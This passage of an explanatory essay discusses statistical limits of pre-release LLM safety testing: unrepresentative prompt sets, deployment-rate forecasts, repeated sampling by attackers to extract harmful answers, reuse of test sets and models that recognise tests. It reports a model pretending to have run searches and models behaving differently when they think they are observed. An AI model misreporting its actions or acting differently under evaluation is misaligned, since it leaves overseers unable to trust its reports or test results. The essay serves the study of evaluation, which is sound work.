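The 3/n limit doesn't apply if testers wrote or selected the prompts. Suppose they wrote 1,000 requests about fraud and weapons, and the fine-tune made the model refuse questions about medicine doses. The result could be clean even if half of all real prompts were about doses. As Kaur points out, a clean result on prompts from one source puts no upper limit on failures in another without an assumption that connects the two.

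It is often doubtful that a fixed evaluation set represents the prompts outside it. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user prompts and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The real prompts came from ordinary use, though, so the test sets may still resemble real attacks.

OpenAI has tested how much the choice of prompts matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the rate of each type of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. They compared these forecasts with ones based on real prompts selected because they had caused misbehaviour before. Among types of forbidden content whose rate later changed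 by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for the selected prompts. One likely reason is that earlier models had already failed on the selected prompts, which left little room for results to get worse.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the live product.

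Outside researchers rarely have access to recent logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of their predictions, 95% were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate, but errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, which are rare in the old conversations. (All these forecasts concern average rates, which can fall while individual prompts get worse.)

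### Users who look for failures

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of prompts gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation and states that the calculation assumes independent use by people who aren't attacking the model. An attacker who finds one worsened prompt can send it thousands of times and post it online. A prompt type that made up one in 100,000 prompts last month could then become common within days.

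If a model's answers are random, an attacker may get a harmful one by repeating the same prompt instead of finding a new one. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests to a small Llama model. When the model always chose its most likely next word, 1.6% of requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer.

A developer can test for this by hiring people to attack the new model, but Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, as a single trial. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To know those percentages, the developer would have to test the team on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and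 Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish such figures.

### Using the same set again

The 3/n limit applies when the developer tests one finished model on prompts that were not used in making it. But a developer may train many candidates and release the one with the best results.

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates on the same 1,000 prompts, and each candidate makes a different random 0.3% of the source worse. Each has a 5% chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one looks clean is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 candidates, it is 92%. The developer would release the clean one and quote a limit of 0.3%, although it is no better than the rest and makes 3,000 prompts a day worse on the million-prompt service. A fresh random set of 1,000 prompts would include at least one that it makes worse 95% of the time.

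If the developer fixed the candidates in advance, the correction is fairly small. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 raises the limit for a clean candidate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

The correction doesn't work if results on the set guided the training. A developer might find three worsened prompts, add them to the training data and run the set again. The second run will probably be clean because the model was trained on those three prompts, but the many similar failures outside the set may remain.

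Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer. In their experiment, the score was the probability that a reply began with a secret password, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later instead. They therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. The training had not just moved the leaks to later in the reply, but they needed a measurement not used in training to establish this.

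### Models that recognise a test

Even if the prompts cover a representative list of topics, the results may mislead if the prompts look like a test and the model behaves differently in tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Replayed real conversations looked much more natural, and their rates of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in live use.

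A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in open models' written reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of the compliance gap, which measures how much a model's willingness to comply depends on whether it thinks its answers are observed. Only 5 of the 25 models in that study had a gap above 1%.

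In other experiments, reported in *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was a test greatly reduced a bias towards their own values in almost all of the models tried. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

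When comparing two models, the main danger is that the fine-tune changes how the model reacts to tests. It might learn to be careful only when a prompt looks like a test, and then do worse with users than the old model did. Model versions can differ in how much they talk about being tested. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than earlier models. This is a good reason to include replayed real conversations in the set, though it doesn't suggest that every clean result comes from a model behaving differently under test.

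### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the evaluation. They measure each prompt's probability of producing a bad answer, which can be above zero even if no bad answer has appeared. They then track how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts and extend that trend to larger sets.

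Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes that it shrinks by another sixth each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Prompts | Exponent | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
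| 100,000 | 3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | about 1 in 800 |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source and that users don't adapt to the model.

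Measuring small probabilities by direct sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a copy of the model, altered to give harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the copy counts as one thousandth of an answer. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also forecast the worst results on unseen prompts quite accurately. However, they had split rewordings of the same 309 requests at random, so the data behind the forecast probably included near-copies of most unseen prompts.

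Forecasts can fail badly when later prompts include a rare kind that the evaluation set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. If the fine-tune worsened only answers about one unusual medicine, and the set contains no questions about it, the trend among the other prompts may show no sign of the problem.

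Even accurate forecasts can't show whether the fine-tune made any individual prompt worse. Forecasts for the old and new models could show that the highest failure probability among a million prompts will probably fall from 1 in 800 to 1 in 2,000. A prompt that used to fail once in a million runs could still fail once in 3,000 after the fine-tune.
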